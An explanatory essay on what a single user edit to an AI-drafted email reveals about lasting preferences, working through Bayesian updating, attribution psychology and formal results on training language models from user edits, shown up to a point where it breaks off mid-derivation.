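# What a Single Edit Shows About a User's Lasting Preferences

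## Why one edit has several explanations

Many writing assistants use a large language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to generate more of it) to draft an email, a summary or a medical note, which a person then revises before using. Researchers have tried to infer from these revisions what a person wants, so that later drafts need less editing. The revisions are a by-product of ordinary work, so nobody would have to fill in a questionnaire about style or pay annotators to rank outputs. But a revised text does not include the reason for the revision.

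*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2025) presents an assistant for people who organize university seminars. Much of its work is drafting emails to possible speakers. In one example, the assistant writes to a speaker called Jack to ask which dates would suit him and signs off with "Best regards", which the organizer changes to "Thanks". Suppose the organizer changes nothing else. How should the assistant sign off the next email?

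What the edit shows about the organizer's preferences depends on why they made it. It may express a lasting preference, one the organizer holds over time and across occasions, such as finding "Best regards" stiff and never writing it. It may express a context-specific need, which belongs to one kind of document, recipient or occasion. Perhaps Jack is an old friend, or perhaps the organizer signs off with "Thanks" whenever an email asks for a favour. It may mark a change of mind, if the organizer was content with "Best regards" until last week and then decided that the whole correspondence sounded too formal. Or it may be noise, an edit that reflects no preference at all, such as a slip or an arbitrary rewording.

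| If the edit reflects | the next request to Jack | the next email to a senior professor | past emails left with "Best regards" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a lasting preference | should end "Thanks" | should end "Thanks" | were oversights, or not worth the trouble of changing |
| a context-specific need | should end "Thanks" | may well keep "Best regards" | were right for their occasions |
| a change of mind | should end "Thanks" | should end "Thanks", if the new wish covers all emails | were right then and mislead now |
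| noise | can end either way | can end either way | carry no information about the closing |

Under three of the four explanations, the assistant should do the same thing in the email most like the one just edited. An assistant that writes "Thanks" to Jack again will therefore probably please the organizer, but its success will show almost nothing about what to write to anyone else. A lasting preference is even harder to tell apart from a change of mind, because the two differ mainly in what the organizer preferred before the edit, and if the edit is to the very first email, there are no earlier emails to check.

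The context-specific explanation also covers many possibilities. Suppose five features of the email could matter: the recipient is Jack, he is a peer, the email makes a request, it is a first contact, and it concerns this seminar. The scope of the preference, meaning the range of contexts in which it holds, could require any combination of these features, including none, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidate scopes, from "all emails" to "first requests to Jack, as a peer, about this seminar". One edit fits all 32. If the organizer makes the same change in an email that differs only in being a follow-up, the 16 scopes that require a first contact drop out, provided that neither edit was noise. The content of the preference is also uncertain. The edit fits "prefers 'Thanks' as a closing", "prefers short closings", and "prefers an informal tone", and each of these would change different sentences in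 the next draft.

### Corrections of fact

Some edits fall outside all four explanations. Suppose the draft offers Jack a slot on Friday, October 4, and the organizer changes it to Thursday, October 3 because the draft was wrong, not because they prefer Thursdays. To avoid mistaking such corrections for preferences, Long and colleagues instruct the language model that summarizes email edits to first decide whether an edit concerns format or style. If it concerns content, such as a specific date, the model must report that there is nothing to learn.

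The correction may still teach the model something about accuracy. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied clinicians' edits to medical notes drafted by a language model, asking whether the material given to the model supported each change to clinical content. The same test applies to the seminar. If the right date was in a calendar the assistant could read, the mistake was avoidable, and training on the correction makes sense. If Jack gave the new date over the phone, no assistant could have known it, and a model trained to reproduce such corrections learns to make up dates. Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes in a set of 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one unsupported change. The data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the figure, and clinicians probably know more that never reaches the model than a seminar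 organizer does. Still, a learner that treated every edit as a lesson would often be wrong in that setting.

It is sometimes unclear whether an edit corrects the text or changes its style. Jeong and colleagues note that condensing a passage, or stating a diagnosis with more or less confidence, alters the clinical content and can also be a matter of personal habit. Adding "Thanks" can be ambiguous too. Invited speakers do the organizer a favour, so the organizer may have added the word to express gratitude that the draft had left out. In that case, the edit repaired an omission and had little to do with how the organizer likes to close a letter.

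### What the learner records

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, gave the problem a compact form. The user and the assistant interact over $T$ rounds, and round $t$ goes as follows:

1. The user and the surroundings supply a context $x_t$. It includes the request and whatever else the software can read, for example the text on the screen, the time or the user's calendar.
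2. The assistant writes a draft $y_t$.
3. The user turns the draft into a revised version $y'_t$, or leaves it alone, in which case $y'_t = y_t$.
4. The learner, the part of the system that draws inferences from edits, records the context with the draft and the revised version, and computes a cost $c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$.
5. In round $t+1$ the assistant may use whatever the learner has inferred so far.

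The goal is to make the total cost $\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$ as small as possible. Every use of the assistant provides feedback, so there is no separate training period. Gao and colleagues measure the cost by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Counting whole words as tokens, changing "Best regards" to "Thanks" gives a distance of 2, one replacement and one deletion. Changing "Friday, October 4" to "Thursday, October 3" also gives 2. The distance tracks how much editing the user had to do, but it doesn't distinguish an expression of taste from a corrected mistake.

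To get from costs to preferences, Gao and colleagues assume that in each round the user has a latent preference $f^*_t$ that drives all of that round's edits. This preference is hidden from the assistant and can be expressed in a phrase such as "bullet points". The learner forms an inferred preference $f_t$, which the assistant uses for drafting; their algorithm CIPHER does this with a language model. If the user has a lasting preference, $f^*_t$ is the same in every round. If the need is context-specific, $f^*_t$ varies with $x_t$, and after a change of mind it differs between two rounds even when the context is the same. Noise does not fit the assumption, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that users may make edits that are inconsistent with their own preference. They also write that preferences can evolve over time and depend on information missing from the context.

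The learner has the context, the draft and the revised text, but has to guess the reason for the edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) models the user as an unknown probability distribution $q(y' \mid x, y)$ over revised texts $y'$, given a context $x$ and a draft $y$, with no variable for the reason. An organizer who likes short closings and an organizer who happens to be writing to a friend can produce the same $x$, $y$ and $y'$.

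Users could explain their edits, but Misra and colleagues doubt that they will do so reliably, since people may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them. Long and colleagues observe that users often find out what they want only when they see the system act. The usual substitute is to have a language model guess the reason. Long and colleagues forbid this when the model records an edit, with the instruction "Do not infer motives". The model has to note what changed and in what circumstances, here that "Thanks" replaced "Best regards" when the user first contacted Jack about dates. The guess comes later, when the model that drafts a new email has to judge whether an old style edit suits the new recipient. Keeping the circumstances on record for that decision seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the need to guess.

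A revised text can also contain several edits. The organizer might change the closing, fix the date and cut a sentence in one pass. Jeong and colleagues split such revisions into "atomic edits", each the smallest change in the text that comes from a single intention. This definition suits what a learner needs, but applying it requires some view of the editor's intentions. In their procedure, a language model extracts the atomic edits and describes the intent behind each one, which it has to infer from the text.

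### Drafts that the user leaves alone

Even an unchanged draft has several explanations. Misra and colleagues call it an empty edit and give it a score of zero, the best an assistant can get. But an organizer who leaves "Best regards" in place may like it, may not care, or may be too rushed to change it.

The interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026) give some idea of how mixed the motives are. The researchers had people write a short piece with an assistant that proposed sentences as they typed, then replayed the session to 19 of them and asked what they had been thinking. Some had kept a sentence because they agreed with it, others because they admired the prose or because judging a sentence took less effort than writing one. One participant accepted a phrasing while saying they might have put it differently. Another read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without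 reading to the end. The assistant was deliberately opinionated and suggested single sentences, so the mix may differ for whole emails, though the motives themselves are familiar. Some edits that look like taste may not reflect it. One participant reworded suggestions because using them verbatim felt like copying. Many other wordings would have served that purpose equally well, so a learner that stored the particular words chosen would be storing noise.

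People do not always have a reason to give for their decisions. When people explained their decisions on an AI's writing suggestions in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), one recurring justification for accepting was a vague endorsement with no specific reason. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) recorded whether writers edited an AI-written paragraph separately from whether they preferred it to their own.

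The same doubt applies to the parts of a draft that the user left unchanged. Misra and colleagues point out that a user may improve a draft but stop while it is still far from ideal. The organizer who changed the closing may have left the greeting "Dear Jack" because it was right, or because the closing was the last thing they looked at. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to rework model-written drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until they sounded like themselves. The participants moved the drafts toward their own style, but by an automatic measure of style the results were still closer to the model's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants mostly found the results representative of themselves anyway. The text a person leaves unchanged is therefore text they find acceptable, but it is weak evidence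 of how they would write.

### Generalizing too much and discarding too much

A learner can make two kinds of mistakes with such evidence. It can over-generalize by applying an inferred preference in contexts where the user doesn't hold it, so that "Thanks" ends a careful letter to a professor the organizer has never met. It can also discard too much by attributing the edit to chance or to Jack, so that the organizer has to replace "Best regards" with "Thanks" in every email for the rest of the term.

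Edit distance gives a way to compare the two errors, ignoring the edit and over-generalizing from it. Suppose a share $p$ of the organizer's $N$ emails calls for "Thanks" and the rest call for "Best regards", and the organizer fixes every wrong closing with a 2-token correction. The organizer then corrects $2pN$ tokens if the assistant ignores the edit and $2(1-p)N$ if it writes "Thanks" everywhere. Over-generalizing therefore requires less correction when more than half of the emails call for "Thanks". When fewer than half do, it requires more, and the organizer would have been better off with an assistant that learned nothing. With 30 emails, 20 of them calling for "Thanks", the organizer corrects 40 tokens if the assistant ignores the edit, 20 if it over-generalizes, and none if it gets the scope right.

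The token count leaves out most of what an organizer would worry about. A stiff closing to a friend does little harm, but a breezy one to an eminent stranger can give offence, and nobody can unsend an email. In the walkthrough that Long and colleagues use to introduce their system, the organizer's critical worry is that the assistant will write too casually to a famous faculty member. Discarding too much causes a more mundane problem, which is that the user has to repeat edits. One participant in their study described editing less the second time because changes to greetings and closings had carried over, and that benefit would be lost.

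The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. If a learner discards a real preference, the user will make the same edit again in later emails where it applies, but an over-generalized preference may go uncorrected. Once the assistant writes "Thanks" everywhere, an organizer in a hurry may leave it in a letter where it does not belong. A learner that treats unedited drafts as approval would then count its own mistake as confirmation.

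## How far one edit should change a learner's beliefs

When "Best regards" becomes "Thanks" for the first time, a learner cannot tell which explanation is right, but it can calculate how much more probable each one has become. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, does this in three steps. Start with the probability of each explanation before the edit, its prior. Multiply it by the probability that the user would make this edit if the explanation were true, its likelihood. Then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. For an explanation $h$ and an edit $e$,

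$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')},$$

where the sum runs over every explanation $h'$ on the learner's list.

Nobody has measured these quantities for seminar organizers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the learner starts with a probability of 0.10 that the organizer has a lasting preference for "Thanks", 0.15 that they want it only for this kind of recipient (fellow researchers of their own rank, say), 0.05 that they want it only on that day, and 0.70 that they have no leaning either way. An organizer with any of the three leanings replaces "Best regards" with "Thanks" 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it. An organizer with no leaning makes the same change 5% of the time, as an arbitrary rewording. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of the edit gives 0.08, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.035, and dividing each product by their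 sum, 0.275, gives the fourth column of the table. The last two columns depend on a second email, on another day and to another kind of recipient, for which the assistant again drafts "Best regards".

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the edit | After one edit | If "Thanks" goes in again | If the second draft stays as it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lasting preference | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
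| need for this kind of recipient | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| wish of that day only | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| no leaning | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

One edit is good evidence that the organizer has some leaning, since the probability of that goes from 0.30 to 0.87. It is no evidence at all about whether the leaning is lasting or local. Dividing Bayes' rule for one explanation by Bayes' rule for another removes the sum and leaves

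$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid h_1)}{P(e \mid h_2)} \times \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}.$$

After the edit, the odds of a lasting preference against a recipient-specific need are 0.8/0.8 × 0.10/0.15, or 2 to 3, the same as before. Ten more edits in emails to the same kind of recipient would leave the odds at 2 to 3, because each edit is equally likely under both explanations.

The edit is strong evidence of some leaning because the organizer rewords closings for no reason only 5% of the time. If that rate were 40%, the probability of no leaning would still be 0.54 after the edit. Cheng and Novick (1992) make a similar point about rats, which learn to avoid a new food after one illness. The single trial is informative because the rat has long experience of not falling ill without that food. Likewise, a learner that has seen forty drafts with no arbitrary rewording can learn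 more from one edit than a learner that has seen no drafts.

### The second email

The second email helps distinguish a lasting preference from the other three explanations. An organizer with a lasting preference would now add "Thanks" 80% of the time, compared with 5% under each of the others. If the organizer adds it again, the probability of a lasting preference rises to 0.87. If the organizer leaves the draft as it is, the probability falls to 0.08, because that has a 20% chance under a lasting preference and a 95% chance under each of the others.

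The fall to 0.08 is probably too large a change to draw from an unchanged draft. It rests on the assumption that an organizer who prefers "Thanks" would leave "Best regards" in place only 20% of the time, but people leave drafts alone for many reasons. If a busy organizer would leave it in place 60% of the time in the second email, the probability of a lasting preference falls from 0.29 to only 0.21.

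### When a belief is strong enough to act on

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the inferred preference in the next email. Let $b$ be the editing the user saves if the assistant applies the preference and is right, and $c$ the editing it causes if it is wrong. Applying the preference saves $pb$ on average and costs $(1-p)c$, so it pays when

$$pb > (1-p)c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

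If a wrong guess loses as many tokens as a right one saves, the probability threshold for guessing is one half. This matches the earlier count, in which using "Thanks" everywhere was worthwhile when more than half of the emails called for it. If a right guess saves 5 tokens and a wrong one loses 10, with the extra 5 representing the trouble an over-familiar email can cause, the threshold rises to 10/15, or about 0.67.

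If the next email goes to another peer on another day, both the lasting preference and the recipient-specific need favor "Thanks", so $p$ is 0.29 + 0.44, or 0.73, and the assistant should write it. For any other kind of recipient, only the lasting preference counts, so $p$ is 0.29 and the assistant should keep "Best regards". One edit therefore justifies changing the sign-off for peers but not for everyone. The change for peers clears the bar of 0.667 by a small margin. If the prior for the recipient-specific need were 0.10, with the difference going to no leaning, $p$ would be 0.674. The change for everyone falls well short. With the priors for the other two leanings at 0.15 and 0.05, the lasting preference would need a prior of at least 0.44 for a single edit to justify that change.

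The required probability also depends on the stakes. If a wrong "Thanks" to an eminent speaker counts as 50 tokens, the required probability is 0.91, and even the 0.87 that the learner reaches after two edits in different contexts is too low. Some practical methods use a fixed count of supporting edits instead of a probability, which would not adjust for the stakes.

Acting on a belief also changes the evidence that comes next. Suppose the assistant had written "Thanks" in the second email because of one edit, and the organizer had left it there. If people who want "Thanks" leave it 98% of the time and everyone else leaves it 60% of the time, the probability of a lasting preference rises from 0.29 to only 0.40. If the assistant had kept "Best regards" and the organizer had replaced it with "Thanks", the probability would have risen to 0.87. Holding back means the user sometimes has to make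 an extra correction, but each correction gives the learner more evidence than silent acceptance does.

### Kelley's three tests

Psychologists studied this kind of inference long before writing assistants existed. The social psychologist Harold Kelley asked how people decide whether someone's behaviour comes from the person or from the situation, and summarized his answers in *The processes of causal attribution* (1973). His central idea, covariation, is that people attribute an effect to whatever is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. Three tests check for covariation, and each has a counterpart in a writing assistant's records.

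| Test | Kelley's question | What a learner could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| consistency | Does the person respond this way to the same thing on other occasions? | whether the organizer makes the same change in later emails to peers |
| distinctiveness | Does the person respond this way to this thing only? | whether drafts to professors, students and administrators keep "Best regards" |
| consensus | Do other people respond to it in the same way? | whether other organizers replace "Best regards" in similar emails |

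A single edit answers none of the three questions. Over many emails, the answers form patterns, and *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) lists those for which Kelley made predictions. High consistency with low distinctiveness and low consensus points to the person: the organizer makes the change every time and for everyone, and others don't, which is a lasting preference. Low consistency with high distinctiveness and low consensus points to the circumstances, and so to a passing wish or noise. If all three are high, the cause is the thing people respond to, which here is the draft. The remedy is then to fix the draft for every user and leave this organizer's profile unchanged.

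Kelley made no prediction for the pattern that matters most here, which is high consistency and high distinctiveness with low consensus. An example is an organizer who always writes "Thanks" to peers and never to professors, when other users don't share this habit. McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, read this pattern as a specific habit or attitude of this person toward this kind of thing, which matches a context-specific need. *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance* gives a reason to expect such mixtures. Studies of everyday explanations have found that people judge whether a cause is stable over time separately from whether it is general across situations. A need can be both narrow and permanent, and a learner that stores only "lasting" or "temporary" can't record that.

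McArthur tested the predictions on 87 Yale undergraduates, who read sixteen short reports, such as "John laughs at the comedian," and chose a cause for each. For 64 of them, each report came with three added facts, one each about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency. The other 23 read the reports alone. When the added facts pointed to the person as the cause, students chose the person 86% of the time, compared with 24% when there were no added facts. When the facts pointed to the stimulus, here the comedian, students chose the stimulus 61% of the time, compared with 18%. Consensus mattered least, accounting for about 6% of the variance in attributions to the person, compared with 22% for distinctiveness and 16% for consistency.

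The students also tended to attribute events to the person even when an outside explanation was equally good. Students who had no added facts read four mundane reports, including one of a woman afraid of a dog, and attributed the events to the person 35 times and to the stimulus 3 times. A designer who reads one edit as a trait of the user would be following the same habit and would naturally over-generalize. McArthur's questionnaire gave students the three facts, so it could not show whether people look for such facts on their own.

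Cheng and Novick dispute that the habit is a bias. The three tests cover only part of the relevant data. Consensus, for instance, covers how other people respond to this thing on this occasion, but not how they respond to other things at other times. People fill the gaps with assumptions, and their conclusions may follow correctly from those assumptions. Cheng and Novick instead propose comparing, over all the data, how often the effect occurs when a factor is present and when it is absent. If the organizer writes "Thanks" in 4 of 5 emails to peers and 1 of 10 emails to others, the contrast for "peer" is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a recipient-specific need looks likely. If they write it in 8 of the 10 emails to others, the contrast is zero, so the kind of recipient doesn't explain the "Thanks".

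An edit that most people would make may also reveal nothing about one person's lasting preferences. Suppose that four in five organizers, whatever their tastes, replace "Best regards" in a first request because it reads coldly there. The chance of the edit for someone with no leaning is then 0.8 instead of 0.05, all four explanations make the edit equally likely, and the probability of a lasting preference returns to its prior of 0.10. *When One Model Casts Doubt on Another* (Khemlani and Oppenheimer, 2010) illustrates this with the owner of a wet lawn, who credits the new sprinklers until the morning paper reports rain. The paper uses "explaining away" for a belief that returns to its starting point and "discounting" for one that falls below it. A learner that dropped below 0.10 and concluded that the organizer dislikes "Thanks" would have gone too far, because a fault in the draft is not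 evidence against a preference for "Thanks".

The three tests cannot detect a cause that is the same in every draft. If every user replaces the assistant's standard closing, "Best regards", in every email, the edit doesn't vary with the user, recipient or occasion. To find the cause, the developers would have to vary the draft, for example by giving some users a different closing and comparing how often users edit each one.

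### Generalizing from one example

The four explanations in the table simplify a longer list. The five features of the email to Jack gave 32 candidate scopes, and Bayes' rule works on all 32 in the same way. The probability that the organizer wants "Thanks" in a new email is the sum of the probabilities of the scopes that cover it. Suppose that the edit was not noise and that all 32 scopes are equally likely. An email that shares four of the five features falls under 16 scopes, so the probability is 0.5. Each further difference halves the probability, so it is 0.25 with three shared features and 1/32, about 0.03, with none, since only the scope "all emails" remains. Psychologists have found that the readiness of people and animals to generalize from one example also falls roughly exponentially with distance from it.

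A second edit widens or narrows the range of situations in which the learner should apply a preference, depending on how it differs from the first. Varied examples justify a broader conclusion. If a user makes the same change in a first-contact email and then in a follow-up, for instance, the learner no longer needs to consider whether a later email is a first contact.

Examples that are all alike are harder to interpret. Suppose the organizer's first six emails all go to peers, because the organizer happened to invite peers first, and all get "Thanks". The scopes "peers only" and "all emails" make these six edits equally likely, so the emails leave open whether professors should get "Thanks" too. They would favour "peers only" if someone had picked them at random from the emails in which the organizer wants "Thanks", because six peers in a row would then be unlikely under "all emails". Each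 example would multiply a scope's likelihood by $1/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the number of kinds of email the scope covers, an effect called the "size principle". If peers made up half of all the kinds, the six examples would favour "peers only" by 2⁶, or 64 to 1.

When a user pastes in three old emails to teach an assistant a style, they choose those emails because they are typical. Edits from ordinary work are mostly not chosen this way. A learner that treated them as chosen samples would become too confident that preferences apply only narrowly, and the user would have to repeat corrections whenever a new kind of recipient appeared.

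### Inferring a taste from a few choices

An edit is also a choice among alternatives, and what the alternatives were affects what it shows. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, modelled how young children work out what other people like. In their model each option has a value $u$, the sum of the values a person puts on its features, and the person picks option $i$ with probability

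$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Given a model of how values lead to choices, a learner can use Bayes' rule to infer the values from the choices. The model comes from econometrics, where analysts use it to predict purchases of cars and refrigerators.

In one experiment, a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box, and three- and four-year-olds then chose a toy that the squirrel would like. When the box held only red discs, the children chose the disc 0.96 times out of 2 on average. The figure rose to 1.29 when half the toys were discs, and to 1.67 when 18% were. A squirrel with no preference would always draw five discs from the first box, so that draw is no evidence that it likes them. It would draw five discs from the second box with probability 0.5⁵, about 0.03, and from the third with probability 0.18⁵, about 0.0002.

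An edit is weaker evidence of a preference when the user had few alternatives. If an organizer's department requires "Thanks" in outgoing email, the edit reflects the department's rule. An organizer who clicks on one of two suggested closings has rejected only the other one and may like neither. Someone who deletes "Best regards" and types "Thanks" could have used any closing, so they are less likely to be indifferent to "Thanks".

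Lucas and colleagues distinguish whether a preference exists from how strong it is. In a further experiment, a puppet chose toy A over toy C in 5 of 5 trials and toy B over C in 7 of 10. Although the puppet had chosen B more often, 86% of the 31 preschoolers inferred that it liked A better. A learner therefore has to record how many opportunities the user had to make each correction, as well as the corrections themselves. "Thanks" in 5 of 5 drafts indicates a stronger preference than "Thanks" in 7 of 10, but counting corrections alone would rank them the other way.

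The model from Lucas and colleagues also gives a reason to be slow to conclude that a new user has distinctive tastes. When an adult had shown a liking for raw broccoli over crackers, 12.5% of 14-month-olds offered the adult broccoli, compared with 69% of 18-month-olds. The researchers argue that the younger children may be reasoning well from little data. The theory that everyone likes the same things is simpler than the theory that each person has separate tastes, and a few observations can't justify the added complexity. By the same reasoning, after one edit from a new organizer, the best forecast of their next edit may depend heavily on what other organizers do.

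The model describes children and toys, and that work involved no text editing. It also assumes preferences are stable over time, so it cannot detect a change of mind, however many choices it is given.

### Where the numbers could come from

The calculation is only as good as its priors, so a designer who picks them by feel largely determines the answer. The 2 to 3 ratio between the probabilities of a lasting preference and a local need was set by hand, and the calculation did not change it.

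Records of past behaviour can replace some of the guesswork. Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, measured how often new behaviour recurs in three existing datasets. When people gave a movie a tag they had never used, 63% of those tags appeared again later, compared with 77% of tags already in use. When people asked a question in a community that was new to them, 55% of those communities reappeared, compared with 88% of familiar ones. Of the book ratings, 6.3% were low marks for a genre the reader usually rates highly. After 64% of these, the reader rated the genre 4 or higher again within ten interactions, so most of the apparent changes of taste did not last. An assistant's developers could similarly count how often a first-time change to a closing recurs.

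Such a rate already includes the effect of one observation, so it corresponds to the table's fourth column, not to its priors. It also doesn't distinguish behaviour that returns everywhere from behaviour that returns in a single setting, a question one edit also left open. To measure that difference, the developers would have to count recurrences separately for similar and different recipients. Rates also vary between people. Among 833 Amazon readers with at least two such low ratings, the middle half returned to the genre after 50% to 80% of them, though Kim and colleagues attribute part of that spread to how few such ratings each reader had. Their system assigns no probabilities and keeps unresolved interpretations of new behaviour outside the user's profile.

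The likelihoods also need a source. *Where and What (2026)*, on an assistant that recommends items in a scene, uses a language model to score hypotheses such as "The user wants this item" against the situation and the conversation, then uses the scores in Bayes' rule. With this method, a designer wouldn't have to invent the 0.8 and the 0.05, but the scores are a model's estimates of how people behave, so someone would still have to check them against what people do.

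An edit should carry more weight when it comes from a user whose choices are consistent. *DRACULA (2026)*, which studied what users want from AI agents that write research reports, had people repeat earlier selections. They matched their own first choices at 0.672 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and individuals ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces (2026)* proposes signs that would let the weight vary between one person's judgments, such as how long they took to decide and how consistent they were on similar pairs. It also warns that the usual corrections for unreliable labels assume random noise, while a person's judgments can shift with the criterion they have in mind.

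### When the true explanation is missing

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the explanations the learner considers, so if the right one is missing, the others share the probability it should have had. Suppose the organizer writes "Thanks" whenever an email asks for a favour, and the learner's four explanations don't include this rule. The organizer puts "Thanks" in an email asking Jack for dates and, on another day, in one asking a professor for a title and abstract. The learner now gives a probability of 0.87 to a lasting preference and starts to close every email with "Thanks", including those that only confirm a room.

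Suppose the learner's list also includes "wants 'Thanks' in requests", with a prior of 0.05 taken from the prior on no leaning. After the same two edits, the lasting preference has a probability of 0.61 and the new explanation 0.30. Using "Thanks" everywhere now falls short of the 0.67 bar, but using it in the next request clears the bar at 0.91. The learner could not have noticed from the shorter list that an explanation was missing, because that list already accounted for both edits well.

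*DRACULA* describes a participant who first chose to have a report start with concise definitions of fall detection, since that suited their audience, and later declined the definitions because they already knew what a fall was. The choice depended on whether they would share the report or read it themselves. A learner with no record of who would read the report could only have treated the second choice as noise or a change of mind.

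The table leaves out the possibility that the user changed their mind. This doesn't matter for a first email, but it does once there is a history. Suppose the organizer left "Best regards" unchanged in five emails to other kinds of recipients, then changed it for Jack and for everyone after him. The five unchanged drafts are such strong evidence against a preference held all along that the learner needs five edits in different contexts, including the one to Jack, before it gives the lasting preference a probability above one half. If the table included "a preference that began with this edit" with a prior of only 0.01, that explanation would reach a probability of 0.91 after three such edits.

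A designer can't list every explanation for an edit, but can reserve some probability for "something else". The designer must then decide how likely an edit is under that entry. Suppose it has a prior of 0.05, again taken from no leaning, and gives any email a 50% chance of being edited. The probability of a lasting preference after two edits is then 0.74 instead of 0.87. This makes the learner more cautious, but if "something else" is the truth, the learner still can't determine when to write "Thanks".

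## What formal results on learning from edits assume

The likelihoods in the seminar example were based on guesses. Theorists instead assume a general pattern in how users edit and prove what a learner could achieve if users followed it. Misra and colleagues did this for writing assistants. In their setting, a model first trains on a log of $n$ edits, each consisting of a context $x_i$, a draft $y_i$ and a revised text $y'_i$, and then writes $T$ more drafts for a user.

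The proofs need a definition of the best possible model. Let $c(x,y)$ be the average edit distance when the user receives draft $y$ in context $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the logged drafts. The ideal model $\pi^*$ writes each draft with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The training objective favours drafts that the user changes little, while keeping the new model near the old one. Saving the user a few tokens of editing justifies a large departure from the old model's habits only if $\beta$ is small. The best draft is by definition one that gets little editing, so a poor draft that the user is always too busy to correct counts as good.

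### Three ways to train on the same edit

The simplest method is imitation. It takes the revised text as a sample of what the user wants and picks the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i).$$

With unlimited data, this model learns to write texts like the user's revised ones, which may still be far from ideal. Misra and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, which is 0 if two models write the same texts equally often and 1 if they never write the same text. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, over all drafts, that the user turns a draft into the best text in one edit. One round of editing then shrinks the gap to at most $1-\gamma$ times its size. If the old model is 0.6 away from the ideal and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the revised texts are at most 0.3 away. The bound for the trained model includes both this remaining gap and a sampling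 error, and only the sampling error falls as the log of edits grows. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, training again on edits of the new model's drafts would halve the gap again. But each further round in the procedure Misra and colleagues analyse needs about four times as many edits, so one person's correspondence would soon run out.

Comparison asks less of the revised text, only that it is better than the draft. Misra and colleagues use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard way of training a language model on pairs of a better and a worse text. Let $g(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the new model writes $y$ more readily than the old one did. DPO maximizes

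$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(x_i, y'_i) - g(x_i, y_i)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Training raises the probability of the revised text relative to the draft, with each probability compared with the old model's. The bound on the trained model's gap from the ideal shrinks to zero as the number of edits grows, even if each edit improves the draft only a little. The number of edits needed grows with a coverage constant, which is large when the logged pairs provide little information about the texts that other models would write. The proof also needs a strong assumption about users, the balance equation discussed below.

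The remaining method uses only the edit distance. The learner fits a function that predicts a draft's edit distance from its context and text. Where the log leaves doubt, it assumes the highest edit distance consistent with the data, and it trains a model to keep that value low. The proof doesn't need the balance equation, but it does need the logged drafts to include the good texts reasonably often, since the learner sees edit distances only for what the old model wrote. If the ideal closing is almost always "Thanks" and the old model wrote it 1% of the time, the relevant factor in the bound is about 100. The method makes no use of the word "Thanks" that the user typed. Misra and colleagues did not run this method, citing the difficulty of implementing it.

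Each method has its own weak spots when the reason for an edit is unclear.

| What happened | Imitation | Comparison | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user left the draft alone in a hurry | the model learns to write it again | no effect | the draft counts as perfect |
| The user fixed the closing and ignored a clumsy greeting | the model learns the clumsy greeting too | the pair is correct as it stands | the draft looks better than it was |
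| The user changed a date after a phone call | the model learns to write a date it couldn't know | the new date counts as better than the old | the draft counts as faulty |
| The user reworded a sentence for no reason | the model learns the new wording | the new wording counts as better | the draft counts as faulty |

The "no effect" in the top row follows from the formula. If $y'_i = y_i$, the two terms cancel and the edit contributes $\log \sigma(0)$ regardless of the model. Comparison therefore doesn't count a hurried user's silence as approval, but it also misses real approval when a user leaves a draft alone because they like it.

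### The edit as a noisy vote

The balance equation connects what users do to the ideal model. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the user turns $y$ into $y'$. Misra and colleagues assume that for any two texts

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

If the ideal model would write "Thanks" four times as often as "Best regards", the user must be four times as likely to change "Best regards" to "Thanks" as to do the reverse.

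Now take all the logged edits in a given context that involve the same two texts, and ask how often $y'$ was the revised version. The pair arises in two ways. Either the model wrote $y$ and the user changed it to $y'$, or the model wrote $y'$ and the user changed it to $y$. So the share in which $y'$ wins is

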